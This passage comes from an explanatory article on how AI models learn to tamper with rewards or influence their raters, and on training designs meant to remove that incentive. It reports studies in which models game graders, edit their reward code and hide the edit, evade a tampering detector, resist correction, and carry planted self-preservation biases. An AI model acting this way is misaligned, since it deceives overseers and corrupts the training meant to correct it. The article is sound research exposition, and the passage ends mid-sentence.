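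But the reward model trained on these pairs did learn a bias towards the word, scoring the "AI" version higher in 77% of otherwise similar pairs. Optimising against it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, raised the share of answers mentioning "AI" from 0.194 to 1.00. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model, had the same result. Best-of-$N$ sampling with 16 answers to choose from raised the share from 0.20 to 0.60. Only about a fifth of the prompts in the dataset contain the trigger "can you", so PPO and DPO spread the behaviour well beyond those prompts.

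The rise to 100% under PPO is partly due to a very weak KL penalty, with $\beta = 0.001$. At that setting, an ideal optimiser would multiply the odds of one answer over another by about 22,000 for a reward advantage of 0.01.

The trigger was unnecessary. When the researchers trained a model without it to give both kinds of answer to any prompt, best-of-$N$ amplified the bias nearly as much as possible. The last row of the table shows the maximum, which would occur if every prompt had the same starting rate and an "AI" answer won whenever the sample contained one.

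| Answers to choose from | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured bias rate | 45.4% | 65.0% | 81.6% | 93.6% | 97.2% |
| If biased answers always won | 45.4% | 70.2% | 91.1% | 99.2% | >99.9% |

Best-of-$N$ also amplified nine more worrying biases, each built into a separate model. Three were propaganda for sexism, populism or militarism, and three promoted Tesla, Coca-Cola or Nike. The other three were tendencies to protect the model's own existence, ask for more resources or seek better reasoning abilities.

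The original gap in quality was very large because one kind of answer was helpful and the other was dangerous. The bias rate still rose from 11% to 33% when the biased answers were only slightly better, but it didn't rise when the two kinds were about equally good.

### How much of this is tampering?

Corrupted data explain only part of the effect. Hahm and colleagues also tried four outside reward models, which all scored answers without "AI" higher when the content was otherwise similar. Best-of-$N$ still amplified the bias, because the model produced few good answers without the word.

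To isolate the effect of the data, the researchers fitted new reward models to the corrupted comparisons and used them to train two other small models that had no built-in link. The bias rate rose from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other, measured at the point where answer quality was highest. The data can therefore pass the bias to a new model, but the effect was much smaller in this test than in the main experiment.

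Training also did not reward the model for skewing the comparisons, since the model had written its answers before the reward model existed. A model could in principle use the same mechanism deliberately to preserve a bias, by doing its best work only when it included the bias. The experiment shows that this could succeed but gives no evidence that any model has tried it.

### Why the usual repairs fell short

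Because a tampered model gives two distinct kinds of answer, Hahm and colleagues looked for two clusters in the model's internal representations, one scoring higher than the other. Their test flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the tampered model and two for an ordinary one. The most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts was "can you", which was a clue to the trigger. But 56% of the flagged prompts didn't contain the trigger, and the test missed 44% of the prompts that did. Answers can also form clusters just because some are better than others.

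Three reward models designed to resist reward hacking did no better overall. InfoRM is designed to discard information that doesn't help predict people's preferences, but here the word "AI" did help predict them. WARM averages the weights of several reward models, but these had all learned from the same skewed pairs. RRM adds comparisons in which the loser answers a different prompt, to stop irrelevant features from predicting the winner. Even with these added, pairs where only the winner contained "AI" were more than twice as common as pairs where only the loser did.

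| Reward model | Highest bias rate under PPO | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| WARM | 1.00 | Above 0.90 |
| RRM | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| InfoRM | 0.59 | 0.64 |

A win rate of 0.5 would mean no improvement, so the two methods that limited the bias also prevented most of the gain in quality.

Collecting fresh comparisons from the trained model eventually helped, but with a similar drawback. By the fifth round, 65% of the pairs had "AI" in both answers, up from 3%, and such pairs provide no evidence about whether the word is good. The bias then grew much more slowly, but so did the quality.

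Mixing in ordinary data doesn't always remove the bias either. When 5% of the pairs matched a good answer containing "AI" with a bad answer that lacked the word, best-of-$N$ amplified the bias about as much as with the original tampered data. The other 95% presumably gave little evidence for or against preferring "AI". Developers would need comparisons in which good unbiased answers beat biased ones, and they would have to know which bias to look for to write them.

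### An unplanned case

Hahm and colleagues leave open whether this kind of link arises in normal training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a similar case that nobody planned. ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often after the release of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76% of the datasets checked, the reward for that style tended to score answers mentioning goblins or gremlins above other answers to the same problem.

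Responses written with the Nerdy personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained two-thirds of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as other responses. The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI found many creature words in the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. It describes a feedback loop in which a model's own outputs become training data and strengthen the habit. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did.

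A harmless quirk can become attached to a style that training rewards and then pass into a later model. The case doesn't show that human comparisons caused the problem, because OpenAI doesn't say how it built the Nerdy reward. Goblins are easy to notice, but a slight preference for one brand of car could last much longer before anyone asked where it came from.

A model can also learn to cheat from another model's outputs. *Countdown-Code* gives models a math puzzle that they can either solve or appear to solve by manipulating the test. Models trained on another model's outputs learned to cheat even when only 1% of those examples involved cheating, and later reinforcement learning made the cheating more common.

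### From flattery to editing the reward

An agent that can change its own score doesn't need to influence the preference comparisons. Everitt and colleagues analysed this behaviour, called reward-function tampering, in their gridworld. In 2024, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a language model rewarded for milder forms of cheating would go on to tamper with its reward function.

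Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) trained a model on a series of tasks that allowed increasingly serious cheating. The first rewarded it for echoing the user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. Finally, the researchers gave it access to a version of its own code, including the part that set its reward, but never trained it in that situation.

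The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials and took steps to hide the edit in seven of those. A control model trained only to be helpful never tried to edit its reward in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have done so about 137 times, so chance can't plausibly explain the difference.

Adding standard harmlessness training didn't significantly change how often the model tampered. Training away its sycophancy reduced the tampering substantially but didn't eliminate it. This suggests that sycophancy and tampering had something in common, at least in this model.

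The model had learned to falsify checklists as well as to flatter before the final test, so the experiment doesn't show that flattery alone leads to tampering. The researchers deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model that it was in training and gave it a private scratchpad for planning. Hahm and colleagues point out that the files the model edited did not affect its actual training. Anthropic made no claim about how often models of the time would tamper in realistic situations.

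### Does learned cheating spread?

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a progression as optimisation gets stronger, from exploiting a judge's biases to tampering with tests and other parts of the environment. Later experiments support the claim that cheating spreads to new situations, but their results differ on how far it spreads.

In *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models on about a thousand harmless examples of gaming a stated test, such as writing a poor answer stuffed with the phrases that earn points. The models then wrote reward functions that always gave the maximum score. When they could choose their graders, they also tended to prefer people likely to overlook poor work, which is another way to gain approval without changing anyone's mind. But the models learned by imitating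 written examples, and the researchers caution that reinforcement learning on realistic tasks might have different effects.

Anthropic then trained models with reinforcement learning in real programming environments. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, models that learned to cheat there could also start deceiving and sabotaging. Standard safety training on chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

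Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026). The models cheated consistently, but their wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. Among the runs the paper highlights, the average misbehaviour rate across its tests ranged from about 2% to 15%. Much of this came from a single test of whether the model would frame a colleague, which one model did 71% of the time.

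Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, found even less. They let two larger open models discover ways to cheat on coding tasks, without teaching them any first. The models also cheated more on unfamiliar tasks, but scored close to zero on tests of sabotage and similar behaviour. They often tried one trick and gave up. In one environment, the models could search for the file containing their reward function. They rarely did, but they exploited the file when they found it.

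Even this limited spread can make a model's behavior depend more on its beliefs about the grader. Højmark and colleagues applied their test of conflicting beliefs to a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. On one question about coding style, copies with opposite beliefs about the grader differed by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

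The clearest case of learned cheating leading to tampering involves a stronger model. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a model of the same class as Anthropic's Opus on 80 of the company's real training environments that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. In simulations, the trained model was willing to tamper with its own reward function and attack other computer systems to get a better score. Before this training, the model never carried out such attacks.

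The trained model seemed well behaved when there was no clear grader and no chance to gain reward by misbehaving, so ordinary alignment tests could easily miss the problem. The researchers found no sign that it sought reward beyond the current episode, so it had no evident reason to influence future raters.

The Opus-class model and the open models could have had different outcomes because of their abilities, their earlier training or the realism of their environments. The studies differed in all three, so the cause is unclear. According to a comment on Yudelson and Ivanov's post, several unpublished attempts to produce wider misbehaviour this way failed. If so, the published results look more alarming than the full set would.

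Anthropic has also caught milder attempts to please the grader in a normal training run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview in February. The model had started leaving notes for "the reviewer", even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was adding excessive caveats to exploit a reward for honesty. During a month-long freeze in April, Anthropic flagged over 10% of its training environments for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty settings. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

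Anthropic's released models misbehaved less than the deliberately trained one in the same cybersecurity simulations, and Anthropic gives much of the credit to this checking. In December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Better training environments could explain the improvement, but a model that had only learned that graders now punish cheating would also cheat less in tests. Similarly, the late o3 checkpoint mostly kept its promises when it believed its grader rewarded honesty.

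## Can a model be trained on approval that it cannot influence?

Checking training environments closes only the loopholes that people find. Some researchers prefer training objectives under which influencing the approver doesn't increase the reward, so that nobody has to catch it. Their designs replace the approver's actual judgement with one that the model's action can't have changed, such as the judgement the approver held beforehand or would have reached without the model. In the notation of the earlier diagrams, these designs aim to remove the path $A_1 \to \Theta^R_2 \to R_2$, in which an action changes the approver's standards and the changed standards raise a later reward.

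### Judging plans by today's standards

The simplest design scores the whole future with the reward function in force now. A standard agent at step $k$ maximises $\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta^R_t)$, so it gains if the later settings become more generous. *Current-reward optimisation*, which Everitt and colleagues trace to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber on self-modifying programs, changes one subscript:

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta^R_k).$$

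The assistant that spends one of its ten conversations lowering the user's standards scores at most 5.6 in total if its later answers are worth at most 0.6 each by the original standards, compared with 6.0 for honest help.

People may still change the reward function, and the agent's later actions will then follow the new one. In some versions of the design, the agent takes this into account when it plans. In the gridworld, where the initial settings wrongly reward rocks, such an agent foresees that visiting the user would make it collect diamonds, which its present settings score at −1 each. So it avoids the user, leaves the settings alone and collects rocks. It has no reason to inflate its score, but it resists correction. The remaining path is $A_1 \to \Theta^R_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$, which runs through the agent's own later behaviour.

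Other versions of the agent plan as if the present settings would govern all their later actions, even though that may be false. This removes the agent's remaining incentive to avoid the user or flip the settings. It sets off for the rocks, passes through the user's square, gets the correction and collects diamonds. Everitt and colleagues count this as the intended behaviour, but it depends on the user standing on the direct route to the rocks. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would have no reason to go there and would keep collecting rocks.

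Developers who mainly fear accidental damage to the reward function might prefer the version that protects it, while those who expect to make corrections need the version that ignores future changes to it. Developers may also get one of these versions without choosing it. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally produce agents that ignore such changes, while some variants of SARSA, another standard algorithm, may produce agents that plan around them.

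Both versions assume that the reward function is *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent. That is reasonable for a setting in a file, but a person's standards also affect what the person does. Suppose today's user wants to complete a running plan, and the assistant earns reward for each run. Making the user love running would earn more reward even by today's standards, because people who love running run more. This influence follows the path $A_1 \to \Theta^R_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$, which this design doesn't remove.

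### Rigging what there is to learn

An agent that consults only its present reward function doesn't plan to find out what people want. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while pursuing it. Its example is a child who can't choose between banking and medicine and decides to want whatever a parent recommends. Banking is the easier career, so wanting to be a banker brings a reward of 10 and wanting to be a doctor brings 1. If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking the mother teaches the child nothing, and the choice of parent determines the child's goal.

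Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process *riggable*. Let $e(h)$ be the average of the reward functions the agent might settle on after history $h$, weighted by their probabilities. The process is *unriggable* if, from any point onwards,

$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi)\, e(h)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. No plan can then shift, on average, what the agent will come to want.

A riggable process can make an agent accept a guaranteed loss. Suppose the child loses 1 point by asking the mother, whichever career the child ends up wanting. The child still asks her, because doing so earns a reward of 10 − 1 = 9 instead of 1, even though asking her is the worse choice when judged by either career's reward function. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy never accepts such a loss under an unriggable process, and that every riggable process would lead to one under some relabelling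 of the reward functions.

An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns its reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two goals without swapping the sides. The chance of having "white wins" as its goal is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But an agent that swaps the goals will earn its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning.

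The stronger property is being *uninfluenceable*. Facts about the world then fix the right reward function, and the agent's history is only evidence about those facts:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h),$$

where $\mu$ ranges over the ways the world might be. If the parents always agree, the child's question has this form, because asking either of them reveals which world the child lives in. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Conversely, if an agent considers a wide enough range of possible worlds, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that leads to the same best behaviour.

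### Treating ratings as evidence

A designer can make the learning process uninfluenceable by defining the goal as the reward function the user really intends, $\Theta^R_*$, which no action can change. The agent then uses ratings only as evidence about that function, so it has a reason to make them more informative but no reason to distort them. In the gridworld, an agent that knows the user is trustworthy visits the user as soon as it can and then collects diamonds. It would not learn from a source it considered unreliable.

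This relies heavily on the agent's model of how people give feedback. Because nobody can observe the intended reward directly, the agent can't learn that model from data, so the designers have to write it. Suppose they assume users give a thumbs-up to 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. After a thumbs-up, an agent that had thought an answer equally likely to be good or bad would be 75% sure it was good. But if flattering answers get a thumbs-up 95% of the time, whatever their quality, a thumbs-up for a flattering answer is no evidence that it is good.

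An agent whose model leaves out the effect of flattery on ratings has no incentive to flatter for the sake of the rating. But if it flatters for some other reason, perhaps because it learned to from human text, it will misread the resulting ratings and become steadily more confident that people want flattery.

The incentive to gather information can also cause trouble. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates the user about their preferences. An agent with a faulty model of feedback may also dismiss a correction it should have accepted.

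### The reward function the user would have given

A *counterfactual reward function* does without a theory of how ratings relate to intentions. The designers pick a fixed, harmless policy $\pi^{\text{safe}}$. The agent predicts which reward function the user would have supplied if it had followed that policy, and maximises

$$\sum_t R(S_t;\tilde\Theta^R_t),$$

where $\tilde\Theta^R_t$ are the settings in the imagined world and $S_t$ is the state of the real one. The agent can change the real world, but nothing it does there alters what would have happened in the other.

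Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with a note in an envelope. An agent whose goal is whatever somebody will write on the note during the next hour can write the note itself and so choose its own goal. But if the goal is whatever that person *would* have written had nobody switched the agent on, forging the note doesn't change it.

Suppose that in the gridworld $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ walks to the user and stays there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that the settings would have ended up rewarding diamonds, so it collects diamonds without tampering with anything. But if $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ stood still, the user would never have corrected the settings, and the agent would collect rocks. $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ must therefore do no damage and also let the user give the right feedback. This is a problem for a chatbot, because a user who never talks to it may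 never discover a mistake that a good answer would have pointed out.

Armstrong and colleagues ran the career example on a small grid. The agent gets the banker's reward of 10 for reaching the money and the doctor's reward of 1 for reaching a stethoscope, and every step subtracts 0.1. An ordinary agent learns its goal by walking to a parent. The counterfactual agent treats the mother's answer as correct because the harmless policy walks to her. The researchers scored both agents by her answer.

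| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent | Its score | Counterfactual agent | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | Takes the money at once | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | Asks the mother | 5.0 |

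The agent in the middle row avoids learning. Until it asks a parent, its goal is an even mixture of the two careers, and taking the money is worth 4.9 by that measure. Either parent's answer would make its goal the less rewarding career, so it asks neither. The comparison in the last row is less informative, since the counterfactual agent does better partly because the researchers defined the mother's answer as the right one.

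The design has a serious weakness. If an agent's work starts causing damage in the real world and the user tells it to stop, the agent may ignore the instruction, because neither the work nor the instruction exists in the imagined world. Everitt and colleagues suggest letting people replace the whole learning process, and building the agent to plan as if they never would, so that it has no reason to prevent the replacement. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Developers who want an uninfluenceable process must decide many things in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

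### Preferences as they would have developed anyway

Recommender systems are a natural place to try counterfactual scoring because they collect long records of what people were shown and what they chose. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained a model on such records to predict how users' preferences would change under a recommender that had not yet been deployed. They used the model to estimate *natural preference shifts*, the changes that would occur if the recommender chose material at random.

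Their objective adds three scores for whatever the user ends up choosing:

$$\hat r(u_t^{\pi}) + \nu_1\,\hat r(u_0,\pi) + \nu_2\,\hat r(u_t^{\text{rnd}},\pi).$$

The terms measure how much the user would value the chosen item under their actual preferences at that moment, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed naturally. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set how much the last two terms count.

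Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose preferences drift towards whatever they expect to be offered. Users with certain preferences also chose more predictably, so a recommender could earn more reward by moving users towards those preferences. The recommenders were trained with reinforcement learning over ten steps. The table gives their average total scores over 1,000 users' histories, with the three terms weighted equally.

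| Preferences used for scoring | Trained only on engagement | Trained on all three terms | All three terms, trained on a learned model of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 7.49 | 5.28 | 5.48 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 6.21 | 5.61 |
| Natural | −1.09 | 4.57 | 4.43 |

The recommender trained on engagement alone pushed users' preferences into a narrow region and then satisfied them. Judged by their original preferences, users gained nothing from this. Adding the extra terms reduced engagement by about 30% but produced recommendations that the original users would have liked far more. The last column matters most for practical use because that recommender was never trained on the "real" simulated users.

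The learned model was least accurate for the engagement-only recommender, where developers would most need accuracy. It estimated that recommender's combined score at 7.17, when the true score was 3.36. The model still ranked the recommenders correctly, but a developer who looked only at the estimate would have underestimated the harm.

This objective also still lets the recommender gain reward by influencing users. The first term rewards making them easier to satisfy, and the other terms only offset that reward. If changing users increased engagement enough, the recommender would still benefit from doing it. Random recommendations are also a questionable standard for how preferences would change naturally. Carroll and colleagues chose them as a rough substitute for a person who could see everything available and decide freely what to look at. A chatbot has no obvious equivalent, since the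 way a user's views would develop in response to random text isn't a useful baseline.

### Giving no credit for one kind of effect

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, remove the path completely. They split the state of the world into an ordinary part, $S$, and a *delicate* part, $Z$, for which nobody can easily write a good reward and which deliberate action can easily damage. A user's political views are an example. The agent then maximises the reward that each action would bring if $Z$ developed as it would have under a default action $\bar a$:

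$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}.$$

Suppose a robot has to deliver an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but someone is standing on the path beside a river. A standard agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. If the person's position is the delicate state, the agent must evaluate each plan as though the person were still standing there. The short way then earns nothing, so the agent takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way. It adapts to changes in the delicate state but has no incentive to cause them.

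This also handles the case of the assistant that makes its user love running, because the assistant gets no credit for extra runs that come from the user's new enthusiasm. It can still get credit for booking a track or planning a route.

Farquhar and colleagues show that several of the other designs are special cases. A frozen reward model holds the delicate state fixed at its present value, while a counterfactual reward function lets it develop as it would under a harmless policy.

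They tested their objective on a simulated recommender in which users become more interested in whatever they see. They trained twenty recommenders in parallel and replaced the worst with copies of the best every ten steps. This favours recommenders that have made their users predictable, so the researchers scored each one by how well it would have done if its users' preferences had developed without its influence. Preferences then drifted less, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and training took less than 15% longer.

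But users' tastes still drifted. Even a recommender that chose at random changed them somewhat, and an accurate one changed them faster by showing people more of what they already liked. Farquhar and colleagues say that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate state is *stable*, meaning it is unlikely to be harmed when nobody is trying to change it. Suppose the articles that interest a user most also happen to radicalise them. The recommender will show those articles because they interest the user today, whether or not it is rewarded for radicalising them. Sycophancy may well be like this, since the sycophantic chatbots in the political experiments pleased people while making their views more extreme.

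These path-specific effects are also hard to measure. Except for effects within a single step, no experiment can reveal them without further assumptions, because nobody can observe an action changing the ordinary part of the world while the same person's views develop as if the action had never happened. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane and Ward (2023) point out that such objectives could also be used against deception, by treating it as the path to remove, but they developed and tested a different method, called shielding, in two simple games.

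### Rating one action while taking another

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, proposed the design that is easiest to add to existing training methods. The approver scores how good an action would be overall, including its later consequences, so training needs to look only one step ahead. At each step, the algorithm

1. draws an action $a$ and a separate query $k$ from the same policy, independently of each other;
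2. carries out $a$;
3. asks the approver to score $k$;
4. makes $k$ more or less likely according to the score.

Suppose an honest action deserves a score of 1. Tampering deserves 0, but it adds 5 to any score the approver gives at that step. Ordinary training scores the action the model has just taken, so tampering gets 5 and honesty gets 1, and the model learns to tamper.

Now suppose the policy chooses between tampering and honesty at even odds and draws the query separately. Half the time the action is tampering, which adds 5 to the score of either query, so each query gets an average bonus of 2.5. The average scores used in training are therefore 2.5 for tampering and 3.5 for honesty. Honesty leads by 1, which is the true gap, and the gap would be the same at any odds.

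The general proof is almost as short. Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the score that $k$ deserves in situation $s$, and $c$ the amount that tampering adds. A policy-gradient algorithm changes the policy, on average, in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big].$$

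The last term splits into a product because $c$ depends on the action, which is independent of the query. Its second factor is always zero:

$$\sum_k \pi(k\mid s)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s) = \nabla\sum_k \pi(k\mid s) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

Tampering with the scores therefore doesn't change the average update. Individual updates are still noisy, because a query about tampering sometimes coincides with actual tampering and gets a score of 5.

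### Apples and movable blocks

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a 3D game built on REALab, a platform that Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) designed for studying tampering. Most simulated environments deliver rewards through a channel that the agent can't touch, but REALab stores them in the game world as the distance between two blocks. An agent that picks up or pushes one of these blocks changes its own recorded feedback.

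The task was to collect apples. Small ones were worth 1, and a large one behind a locked door was worth 10. The approval scores came from a neural network already trained on the true rewards. The network was not designed to penalise tampering.

| Training signal | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards stored in the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
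| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards that the agent can't touch | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is roughly the rate at which agents move them by accident. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that rate. One-step approval without decoupling gave much of the improvement over ordinary rewards. Agents trained this way collected apples normally and tampered only when they came close to a block.

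The detector had caught every case of tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it. But an agent that trained against it learned to shift each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. This is a good argument for removing the incentive to tamper instead of relying on punishment, although the researchers think doing both would work best.

### When reading the answer is what persuades

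The proof assumes that tampering raises every score equally. Uesato and colleagues admit that this is often unrealistic, because some actions increase approval only for themselves. In the example, suppose tampering adds 5 to later scores for tampering and nothing to scores for honesty.

| | Ordinary training | Decoupled, tampering raises every score | Decoupled, tampering raises only its own |
|---|---|---|---|
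| Honesty | 1 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Tampering | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Tampering again scores higher than honesty in the last column, but its bonus now depends on how often the policy already tampers. If the policy tampers with probability $p$, tampering scores $5p$ on average, which beats honesty only when $p$ is above 20%. Ordinary training would reward tampering however rare it was, but decoupling would still protect a policy that rarely tampers. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a guarantee along these lines is possible.

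A chatbot's answers are a harder case. An approver can score the proposal "move the block" without anyone moving the block, but they have to read a persuasive answer to score it, and reading it persuades them. The tampering then happens through the query every time, so drawing a separate action doesn't prevent it. The false message about the flight would earn its thumbs-up under decoupled approval, just as it does under ordinary training. Kumar and colleagues make the related point that tampering is easier to avoid when a task involves inanimate objects than when it requires talking to the supervisor.

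Decoupling could still help with influence that spreads from one answer to the next. If an assistant's reply puts the user in a generous mood, the user might rate anything generously for a while, which is close to what the proof assumes. With a coding agent, a developer could draw two commands from the agent at the same point, run one and ask a reviewer about the other, so that a command that corrupts the stored ratings wouldn't be the one that benefits. The reviewer would have to judge commands without seeing what they do, which Uesato and colleagues expect to be harder than judging real results.

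### What would a language model need?

| Design | What a chatbot developer would need | The nearest thing researchers have tried |
|---|---|---|
| Current-reward optimisation | Ratings collected before the model can affect the raters | Ordinary RLHF with a frozen reward model |
| Inferring the intended reward | A correct account of how flattery and hidden errors affect ratings | Training that allows for a simulated evaluator's beliefs |
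| Counterfactual reward function | A prediction of how each user would rate answers after using a harmless assistant instead | Small gridworlds |
| Natural-shift penalties and path-specific objectives | A model of how each user's views develop with and without the assistant | Simulated recommenders |
| Decoupled approval | Approvers who can judge a reply without being swayed by it | A 3D game |

Only current-reward optimisation is in everyday use with language models, and developers adopted frozen reward models mainly for practical reasons. Published work applying decoupled approval to language models is hard to find, although a company could have tried it without saying so.

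The counterfactual designs seem impossible to apply to individuals, since nobody can both use an assistant for a year and not use it. Averages across groups are easier to estimate. A developer could keep some users on a fixed, harmless assistant and train the new model's reward only on their ratings. The new model would then not be rewarded for gradually changing its own users, but those users' ratings would have no influence on its training. It could still be rewarded for an answer that misleads the person rating it.

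### Training without approval

One proposal avoids the problem by leaving approval out of training. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates the probability that statements are true. Its training is *consequence-invariant*, meaning that each update depends only on a fixed dataset and prior assumptions, never on what happened after someone used a prediction. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) describes this property as preventing deployed outputs from carrying any learning signal back into the model.

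The dataset also separates claims from facts by recording most text as "this person wrote that…", so the system learns that people say flattering things without learning to say them itself. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. They reason that serious harm would require the predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in training encourages that pattern. The paper gives requirements for the step that labels the text but doesn't provide a finished algorithm, and it doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse.

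To turn a predictor into an assistant, separate software would have to decide what to ask it and what to do with the answers. Bengio and colleagues want that software to follow explicit rules that people can audit, but the rules could easily reintroduce selection for approval. Suppose the software used the predictor to forecast which of sixteen replies the user would like best, then sent that one. Even an honest forecast would then be serving as a reward model, and the software might often send the most flattering reply.

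## Does short-sighted training remove the incentive?

Short-sighted training gives a model no reason to lower a user's standards to raise its later scores, as the ten-conversation example showed. A developer who wants to keep training on approval could therefore shorten the optimisation horizon.

But many useful actions also bring benefits only later. A coding agent that writes careful tests before it writes the program may get no immediate reward for them, so training that counts only immediate results would teach it to skip them. In 2014 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed *approval-directed agents* as a way around this. Such an agent takes the action that its overseer would rate most highly after thinking about it at length. An overseer who understands why tests matter will approve of writing them, even if the agent never looks ahead. The same overseer would probably reject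 a plan to weaken their own standards, because they rate the plan before it can affect those standards.

### What changes with the horizon

Researchers have disagreed about whether short horizons prevent influence. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects. One is that a short horizon limits which strategies training can find. If it takes five steps to talk someone into a new belief, training with a three-step horizon can't find that strategy.

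The horizon also affects whether influence is worth its cost, and here they prove a theorem. It deals with a person who has two possible cognitive states. Some action within the system's reach moves the person from the original state to the other, nothing moves them back, and every action has a predictable result. Let $\bar r_{\text{changed}}$ be an average score per step that the system can earn in the long run after changing the person, and $\bar r_{\text{unchanged}}$ the best it can earn by never doing so. If

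$$\bar r_{\text{changed}} - \bar r_{\text{unchanged}} > \epsilon$$

for some positive margin $\epsilon$, then over a long enough horizon every policy that maximises the person's real-time scores will influence them.

As with the ten conversations, the system loses points once and gains at every later step, so even a tiny gain per step outweighs the loss if the training horizon is long enough. If changing someone loses the system 5 points in total and raises the score they give at each step from 6.0 to 6.1, the gains make up for the loss after 50 steps. The theorem doesn't specify how long the horizon would have to be for a real person.

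The remaining effect works in the opposite direction, because a short horizon can hide the costs of influence as well as its benefits.

### When the short horizon does the damage

Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a good reaction at first but leaves people disillusioned with the recommendations. Suppose a trusting reader scores a good article 5 and clickbait 7. After one piece of clickbait, the reader trusts the system less and scores good articles 2 and clickbait 3. A recommender that looks one step ahead serves clickbait every time, because 7 beats 5 and 3 beats 2. Over ten articles it earns 34, while ten good articles would have earned 50. (The best plan of all earns 52 by saving clickbait for the last article, when there are no later scores to lose.)

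According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. OpenAI described a similar problem when it blamed short-term feedback for the flattering GPT-4o update.

The myopic recommender gets no credit for disillusioning its readers, and even loses by doing so. It has no incentive to change them under the test based on causal influence diagrams, but it does under the broader definition that Carroll and colleagues use, because every best-scoring policy changes the reader. They conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove all influence incentives.

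### A short-sighted agent with a far-sighted overseer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turn Christiano's idea into a training method for agents that work in several steps. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In situation $s_i$, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action $a_i$ that maximises

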